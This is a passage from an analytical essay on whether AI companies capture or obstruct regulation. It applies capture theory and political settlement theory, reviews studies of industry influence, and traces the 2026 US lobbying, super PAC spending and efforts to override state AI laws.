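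Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. Their model is better suited to an agency enforcing an AI law than to the legislators who drafted it under pressure from lobbyists.

### Proving capture

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railroads. The older the commission became, he wrote, the more it would see things the railroads' way. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it contains only a prediction, by someone with an interest in the outcome. They propose that anyone who claims capture should do three things:

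1. Define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Few claims meet this standard. To show that deleting the audit clause from SB 53 moved policy away from the public interest, a researcher would first have to argue that the audits were worth their cost. The developers' lobbying is evidence of action, but nobody has shown that it caused the deletion.

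The first requirement is the most contentious, because people disagree about what is good for the public. ProMarket mentions legislative intent as one feasible benchmark. A researcher could compare how Illinois enforces its audit law with what the statute says, without deciding whether the statute is wise. This method can detect capture of an agency, but not of the legislature that wrote the law.

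The fact that an industry benefits from a rule is weak evidence that it captured the regulator. The economist Roger Noll warned that every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* describes a famous case in which closer study did not support the claim of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and many later scholars assumed that existing broadcasters had arranged this to keep out competitors. But listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, and researchers found no evidence of improper pressure. Moss and Carpenter add that honest regulators of a complex industry may appear to favour it because they depend on it for information. The resulting regulation may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

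Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would give the public a net benefit of 60. If industry influence reduces that benefit by 30, the public still gains 30. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and abolishing the rule would make the public worse off. If industry influence instead reduces the benefit by 70, the rule does net harm of 10. This is strong capture, and the government should replace or abolish the rule.

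Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation to use against rivals. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. One of their examples is federal preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described. In AI, too, the experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mainly feared absent, weak or lopsided regulation.

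Corrosive capture overlaps with obstruction, but each covers cases the other does not. Obstructing a bad policy is not capture, because the public loses nothing. If a governor drops a good policy out of fear, without the company doing anything, that is obstruction but not capture, because Carpenter and Moss require the industry to act.

### Political settlements and holding power

Capture theory concerns the relationship between an industry and the officials who regulate it. Political settlement theory addresses the broader question of why the same law works in one country and fails in another. The economist Mushtaq Khan developed the framework in *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* (2010) to study developing countries. *Political Settlements and the Analysis of Institutions* (Khan 2018) explains that because rules allocate resources, organisations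 support, resist or distort them according to their interests and abilities. In Lavers's summary of the 2010 definition, a political settlement exists when the distribution of power is compatible with the benefits that institutions produce.

In political settlement theory, a group's power is its "holding power", meaning its ability to inflict losses on others and withstand losses itself for as long as a conflict lasts. A union with six months of strike pay has more holding power than an employer with two months of stock, even if the employer is far richer. The ruling coalition consists of the groups that control the government and the supporters they rely on to keep that control. It has to worry about outside rivals who might replace it and members who might refuse to carry out its decisions.

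If a country passes an annual audit rule, developers have to pay for audits and risk fines, while auditors gain business and companies with good safety records gain an advantage. Each developer weighs whether complying or resisting would hurt it more. If resisting would hurt developers little and the government a lot, they can refuse access, sue, or ask allies in the coalition for an exemption. The government then has to enforce the rule despite the damage, change it, or quietly stop applying it. The rule is more likely to survive if the groups that benefit from it can make abandoning it damaging for the government too.

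Scholars disagree about what a political settlement is. Tim Kelsall defined it as an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict and gives each of them acceptable benefits. Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, objects that this definition assumes the agreement will hold, when the theory is supposed to explain why some agreements hold and others fail. Khan defines a settlement as the pattern that results from the decisions of many organisations, perhaps thousands, whether or not their leaders reached any agreement.

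The disagreement affects how to interpret a voluntary safety agreement between developers and a government. On Kelsall's view, the signatures of the most powerful parties could be the settlement itself. Khan would treat the agreement as a statement of intentions and wait to see whether companies followed it once compliance became expensive. Khan's version is more useful for studying obstruction because it draws attention to what happens after the announcement.

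### How much holding power do AI developers have?

No published study appears to have applied political settlement analysis to AI developers or other digital companies, so the following application is new and untested. Developers have four main sources of holding power:

| Source | Costs a developer can impose | What reduces its power |
|---|---|---|
| Models | It can refuse or delay access to a system the government uses | Rival models, open-weight models and early preparation |
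| Money | It can pay for long lawsuits and campaigns, and absorb fines | Fixed bills and investors who dislike uncertainty |
| Expertise | It can dispute technical standards and withhold information | Government testers and independent experts |
| Allies in government | It can turn one agency, or one level of government, against another | Elections, dismissals and changes of policy |

Anthropic's finances suggest that a developer with huge sales could easily absorb a fine of a few million dollars but struggle through a long conflict that frightened customers away. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. Its cloud commitments, spread evenly, would cost about $45 billion a year over ten years or $64 billion a year over seven. If a dispute cut its sales by a third, its remaining revenue would not quite cover even the lower figure, before salaries and other expenses.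 This calculation is crude, because revenue is growing and the largest payments may come later.

Developers also rely on things that governments can influence. They need advanced chips, which US export controls already cover. A developer may need its home government's permission to build or sell abroad. Data centres need electricity, so the authorities that approve power lines and grid connections can delay them. These are strong forms of pressure, but using them can also hurt the government. Delaying a data centre, for example, deprives the local area of construction work and tax revenue.

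Courts can force a company to pay a fine or open its records, but they can also protect it from government retaliation. The conflicting rulings in Anthropic's case against the federal government show how uncertain that protection is, and this uncertainty favours whichever side is harmed less by delay.

Developers are also rivals. Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law, while the trade group TechNet objected to it. A government facing a divided industry can use one company's support to answer another's claim that a rule is unworkable. A company can also be one government's ally and another's opponent, as Anthropic was in Illinois and Washington, so analysts have to assess its holding power separately for each dispute.

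### Where the theories disagree

Both theories can explain a weak rule after the fact. They make different predictions about what would strengthen it:

| Change | Capture theory | Political settlement theory |
|---|---|---|
| The government bans regulators from later taking industry jobs | Enforcement improves | Little changes if developers can still outlast the government |
| The government pays for a second AI supplier | Little changes, because regulators have the same incentives | Enforcement improves, because a conflict costs the government less |
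| Developers stop lobbying | Policy moves back towards the public interest | Officials still avoid rules that would be expensive to enforce |

These are simplified versions of the theories, and a real case could involve both. For example, a developer might use its friends in an agency to delay the search for a second supplier and so preserve its holding power.

The small number of frontier developers doesn't help to choose between capture theory and political settlement theory. Stigler expected concentrated industries to lobby well, because it is harder for each company to leave the work to others. A settlement analyst would expect the same few companies to be powerful because they are hard to replace. A better test would be a case in which these two sources of power moved in opposite directions, such as a developer that spent more on lobbying while good substitutes for its model were appearing.

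### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably call settlement theory circular. An analyst sees that a company defeated a rule, concludes that the company had more holding power, and then uses that power to explain the defeat. The theory's loose vocabulary makes this easy. *Studying political settlements in Africa* (2017) finds that researchers have used "holding power" in varied ways, and *Towards a universal political settlement concept*, Kelsall's response to Khan, criticizes Khan's concepts and methods as ambiguous. Capture theory has had the same problem. Stigler wrote that researchers should infer the true purpose of a law from its effects, which makes every benefit to industry look deliberate.

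The remedy is to measure power before the outcome is known. Khan accepts that analysts begin with a judgement about who is powerful, but says they should then check it against varied evidence over time. *Political Settlements and Development* (2022), by Kelsall, Schulz and colleagues, goes further by developing ways to measure and code settlements. According to ESID, Kelsall's research centre, the book analyses 42 countries and includes case studies of Ghana, Guinea, Cambodia and Rwanda. The book's model classifies countries by which groups have power and how that power is arranged, according to ESID's introduction to the method.

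For an AI dispute, a researcher could record the following at the start:

- how many months of lost sales the developer could survive
- how long the government would need to replace its model
- which rivals supported the rule
- what legal powers the government had, and whether it had used them before

The researcher would then publish a prediction of the winner. In principle, this answers the charge of circularity, but there are so few frontier developers and completed disputes that even a run of correct predictions could be luck.

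Another objection is that Khan built the framework for developing countries, where formal rules often have less force, whereas American courts regularly enforce laws against very rich companies. Khan's reply to Kelsall partly answers this by using Britain since 1688 as a central example. Britain's settlement has changed gradually, often without any formal agreement, as new technologies and markets created some industries and destroyed others. When coal mining declined, miners lost power along with their jobs. AI could plausibly shift power in a similar way.

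That history shows that the theory can apply to a rich country, but not that it explains much about a particular audit rule. Where courts are strong and officials usually obey them, the law adds to the government's holding power, so a developer should find resistance harder than the framework's original cases might suggest. The theory also describes whole societies, and a few AI companies can be powerful in one area of policy without changing a country's political settlement.

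The last objection is political, because a legislature that expects big companies to capture regulation might conclude that it should not regulate at all. *Law Proofing the Future* makes a version of this argument about AI, warning that large technology companies will shape any AI-specific law to suit themselves. It recommends relying mainly on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud. Critics use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for cases in which an industry warns of capture to defeat a rule it dislikes. For example, a company that would save money if a bill failed can present itself as a defender of small start-ups.

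Carpenter and Moss find the same leap, from identifying capture to recommending deregulation, throughout the academic literature. One example is a 2002 article by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, which concluded that rules on starting a business brought no visible social benefits. Carpenter and Moss trace its influence to a World Bank programme that encouraged governments to loosen such rules. They argue that most capture is probably weak, so abolishing the regulation would usually leave the public worse off. Deregulation can also result from capture, and more of it would then reward the companies responsible.

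The warning may still be correct, whoever makes it. A $2 million audit would cost a start-up with $20 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $500 million only 0.4%. A rule that applied to both could protect large developers from competition. The Illinois law avoids most of this through its revenue threshold, so the warning is a weak argument against it. It would be a much stronger argument against requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model.

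## Interviews, news reports and public comments: studies of industry influence

Research on the AI industry's influence has so far produced much more evidence about what companies did than about whether policy changed as a result.

### Interviews with policy experts

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most in AI.

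| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Claiming that regulation would cost the United States an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |

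The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Experts named donations and gifts in only four interviews, but a single large donation could affect policy more than many dinners.

Some of the answers concern the leverage companies get from technical knowledge. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another expert described companies answering official inquiries slowly or incompletely, so the government never got a full picture. One interviewee also said that companies present AI developers as too important, economically or politically, to interfere with. This form of lobbying aims to persuade officials that they depend on the companies.

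The study has much less on threats. The researchers' list included private threats, but no interviewee named them as important, and the paper omits them from its discussion as less relevant to the United States. Investment in a legislator's district, which is close to financial leverage, did not come up in any interview. Leverage may have been rare in early 2024, or these experts may have been poorly placed to notice it, since very few people would know about a private threat to a governor.

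Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. One expert doubted that developers wanted regulation to keep out competitors, because they had not yet turned their models into successful products, but Anthropic, for one, has since done so. No rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU at the time of the interviews, so none of them could describe how companies behaved once a regulator tried to enforce one.

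### News articles coded for capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of industry influence in the news. This is the study that Zeerak Talat worked on. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, the team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

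| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions, economic coercion of government |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving between government and industry, or owning shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in industry groups, organising small firms to oppose a policy |
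| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, moving to places with weak rules |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Sponsoring research, playing down risks, governments adopting the industry's framing |

The team then applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The articles came from two sources. The team used the first 25 to check that the list worked. These were drawn at random from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. The forum collection was deliberately limited to articles about regulation and capture, so it was bound to contain many examples.

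The other 75 articles came from Reuters. The team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain during three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. These periods covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "antitrust", "summit" or "OpenAI", which left 683. It judged 181 of these relevant from their titles, then took a sample of 75.

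The team found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles (two out of 75). People moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters ones. The low Reuters figures are poor evidence that lobbying is rare, because a news agency reports public events such as summits and lawsuits but seldom learns about private dinners. Interviewees named advocacy as a major channel of influence in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews.

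Elusion of law was one of the most common categories across both sets, along with epistemic and discourse influence. Many instances of elusion are not obstruction. For example, the team coded one company's offer of a choice between paying and giving up personal data as a misinterpretation of privacy law. If the team is right, the company was avoiding a legal duty, but it obstructed policy only if the regulator then failed to enforce the law.

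#### How far the coders agreed

Two members of the team read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they found. Their lists matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. The two readers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list, dropping any mechanism if one of them still thought the evidence for it was insufficient.

Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, so a figure of 21 is not alarming by itself. The 35 articles without any overlap are a bigger problem, because both readers had the same definitions and had taken part in the same project. Some of these differences were oversights, which discussion can correct. Others came from reading the same evidence differently, and another pair of readers might have settled them another way. The total of 249 therefore depends partly on how these two readers settled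 their differences, and small differences between mechanisms mean little.

#### Threats and dependence

The mechanism closest to leverage is "economic coercion of government", in which a company uses a possible economic gain or loss as a threat to change a government's decision. Birhane and colleagues chart its frequency but give no number for it in the text, which focuses on other mechanisms.

Even an exact count would leave out most of structural power, because the team decided that the label should cover only explicit threats. It made this decision after two readers disagreed about an article on a partnership between Mistral, a French AI developer, and Helsing, a German defence start-up. The article presented the deal as Mistral's attempt to build closer ties with the German government. One reader had applied the label, and the team removed it.

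This was a sensible choice for consistent coding, since a reader can point to a threat in the text. But it leaves out cases such as a defence ministry avoiding rules that might upset a developer whose models it relies on. The coercion count also excludes companies that actually move to a country with weaker rules, because the list puts relocation under elusion of law.

Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and interpretive. They state that it does not try to measure the extent of capture and that its results cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. Their public claims are stronger. On the project's web page, they warn that the industry's control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law, and in the paper they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

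The 249 instances are not enough to support that conclusion. They show that reporters described a wide range of company tactics, and that governments often repeated the industry's arguments. They can't show how common such behaviour is in AI policy as a whole, because the team chose articles likely to contain it. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have been pushing harder by then, but a new US administration had also taken office, and Reuters may have covered the subject differently.

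### The argument from national rivalry

Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that appeared alongside these tactics and found at least one in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind in an AI race, came third. Governments most often took up claims about competitiveness, which appeared in 12 articles.

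Appeals to national rivalry can give a company leverage even if it has no intention of leaving, because they can make a government afraid to slow it down. If an audit would delay a developer's next model by two months, the developer can present the delay as a national loss, not just its own, by saying that a foreign rival will use the time to overtake the country. The argument should work best in the United States and China, whose governments can believe they are close to winning.

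*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes examples from March 2025, when the US government asked for views on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. But Vice President JD Vance had already told the Paris summit in February that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The dates alone don't show whether the companies had helped to create this view in earlier years or were telling a sympathetic administration what it wanted to hear.

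The article's main purpose is to test whether the argument is correct. It uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and identifies three assumptions behind it:

1. A country that moves faster gains a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows development substantially.
3. The extra speed improves national security by more than the missing safeguards harm it.

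The article counters the first argument by noting that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up lasting safeguards to extend it by a few months seems unwise. A supporter of deregulation could conclude the opposite, since a country that is barely ahead has less room for delay. Which conclusion is right depends on whether being first for a few months brings some permanent advantage. If it does not, the narrow gap strengthens the case for regulation.

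On the second assumption, the article argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Much of the research it relies on concerns environmental regulation, which studies have generally found to have small effects on competitiveness. These findings are a reason to doubt sweeping claims about the cost of AI rules, but a compulsory test before a model's release could affect companies very differently from a pollution limit.

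The third assumption depends on which dangers a government considers. According to the article, deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads knowledge useful for biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control. A government that cared only about military superiority over the next two years might weigh these dangers differently from one that also worried about terrorists.

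None of this shows that the companies' argument changed a policy. The article's statements were chosen to illustrate a pattern, not sampled from everything companies say, so they cannot show how often companies use the argument or how often officials reject it. Also, if an administration sincerely believes that regulation would let China win, then it wants light regulation, and nobody is obstructing its policy. Any influence from companies would have to come earlier, while officials were forming that belief.

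Studies using different methods found that the argument is common. Wei and colleagues heard in 2024 that companies regularly used it with policymakers, and it appears in both the news articles and the companies' own submissions. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single count.

### Evidence in public comments

Submissions like OpenAI's and Google's are part of a formal process. A US agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them before it decides. Agencies also ask for information before proposing a rule. The comments are usually published, so researchers can see what a company chose to tell the government.

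*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test information capture, the theory that companies gain control over regulators by giving them large amounts of technical material that few others can match or check. If companies do this through public comments, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters' do.

The team found 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten federal agencies, that had led to some government response. These had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were less than two pages long, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and files with little readable text. That left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In a test on hand-labelled comments, the model extracted between 81% and 90% of the citations,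 depending on their form, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, and the gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate.

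Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case. If so, a company's own comment shows only part of what its industry told the regulator.

The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found, but businesses did not. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them (13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of businesses' self-citations, 64% were to preprints, papers released before peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.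 The paper's discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in its data universities had written 40% of the research they cited, and businesses 16%.

These results are good evidence that companies do not overwhelm AI regulators with citations. Wei and colleagues' interviews also support this, since information overload came up in only one of the 17. Information management, which usually means withholding information, came up in nine, and counting citations cannot detect what a company left out.

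Citations also don't measure the knowledge that makes a regulator dependent on companies. A developer's most useful information might be the result of an internal safety test or the true cost of an audit, and there may be no public document to cite for either. The study also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its data. Its business category covers companies of every kind, and a frontier developer might behave differently from a hospital supplier worried about a rule on medical software.

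### Whether comments change rules

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence influenced regulators, because many of the requests they studied have not led to a regulation. They also review research on other US rules. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced groups, particularly businesses, have more effect on final rules than others. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which large companies can easily afford to provide.

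But an agency may discuss a comment at length without following it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to protect their rules in court. Frequent mentions of Anthropic or OpenAI in a future AI rule would therefore not show that either company shaped it.

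A better study would compare the proposed and final text of an AI rule and check each change against developers' requests. It would also need to record who else asked for the change and what reasons the agency gave. Influence would be most likely where only developers had asked for a change and the agency's staff had advised against it.

Even that design would miss decisions that officials make out of fear, without any request from a company. Birhane and colleagues mention a possible example in passing, in which German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies. Unless companies had encouraged that fear, this would be a case of structural power without lobbying.

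## Spending and votes: the US fight over state AI laws

Congress votes in public, so its votes are a better test of the industry's financial influence than an agency's response to comments. Since 2025, much of the AI industry has wanted Congress to override state AI laws. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not done so, although two networks of campaign groups with backers in AI had spent more than $110 million on that year's elections.

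### Lobbying by AI companies

In their required federal lobbying reports for July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a quarterly record for the company. The total is $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put it at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia used a definition from tax law while Anthropic and OpenAI used the one in the lobbying statute.

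These sums are new for the developers but ordinary for the technology industry. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

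A lobbying report lists the bills a company discussed, but not which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that the spending totals cannot show whether any decision changed. On 29 September, at the end of the record quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and external audits. President Trump called the agreement morally binding. Lobbying may have helped the companies get promises instead of a law, but the administration had opposed strict AI rules since early 2025 and might have preferred promises anyway.

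### The two campaign networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces this freedom to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Most of the money pays for advertising, and the AI groups' ads often have nothing to do with AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Such ads can help a politician win, and perhaps make her grateful, but they don't persuade voters about AI policy.

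Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants a single national framework for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI says it is independent of the group.

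Public First Action, a nonprofit that runs several super PACs and supports stricter AI rules, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Half of its donations came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. Anthropic's donations may still help the group campaign, because using them for public education frees up other donations for elections.

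The networks' positions overlap. Leading the Future says it supports the final version of New York's AI safety law, and Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). The networks disagree mainly about how much the federal government should require before it overrides state laws.

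### New York's 12th district

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote that law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was far from the front of the field and that the attack helped his campaign. By the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. Other safety groups brought the total on his side to $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

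Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite and had benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leading the Future could claim a victory but gained little on policy, because Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He told the companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The main purpose of the spending may have been to frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending partly signals that the industry will target anyone who pushes for regulation without its input. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) similarly noted that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. If a legislator somewhere dropped an audit bill after watching Bores lose, a count of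 wins and losses would miss it. Such obstruction would still be instrumental power, because the legislator would fear attack advertisements rather than the loss of a model or an investment.

Other politicians don't seem to have been scared off. The day after the primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were far from silenced. The race also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested strongly. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

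### The November midterms

NDTV Profit gives each network's overall results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

Stan cites a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from an independent tracker. Public First's figure is self-reported. Leading the Future also spent at least $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count of congressional seats leaves out.

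Leading the Future's 85% win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A fund that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each had a 50% chance would expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners even if its money had no effect, one more than Leading the Future's 41.

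Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The House candidates it backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans supported by Public First lost too, though Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act.

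These losses don't prove that AI money drives voters away, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that was competitive, with or without that money. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

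Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor hopes. Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI.

### Attempts to override state laws

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result by December 2026 |
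|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | No enforcement for 10 years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Preemption without a meaningful federal standard | Republican leaders gave up |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits and loss of broadband money | No state law overridden by the order itself |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Preemption of laws that impose "undue burdens" | Not enacted |
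| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models | Not enacted |
| November 2026 | Redraft of the FRONTIER Act | Preemption of less strict laws only | Under negotiation |

Senator Ted Cruz led the campaign for the ten-year moratorium. The Senate voted against it a month before Leading the Future launched, so the vote is not evidence of what the super PAC's money could do. It does show that few senators supported removing state rules without replacing them.

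The defence bill is a better test because by then Leading the Future had about $100 million and the president supported preemption. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, Trump endorsed the effort shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who runs an organisation financed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. The timing suggests that the industry had access to the president and perhaps influence over him. But the industry still could not get the preemption clause through Congress, against opposition from child-safety groups, Trump allies such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

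Trump then issued Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump used this one to put pressure on the states. It told the Department of Justice to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered onerous (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It also directed Commerce to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with such laws. This used the states' dependence on federal money much as a company might use a government's dependence on investment. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

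In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws but leave general laws in place, including those that protect children and consumers. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and favoured industry-led standards. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

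In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered defenders of state AI laws much more. Their draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This requirement would have been stricter than the annual audit rule in Illinois that it displaced, but it would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

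*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several advocacy groups criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

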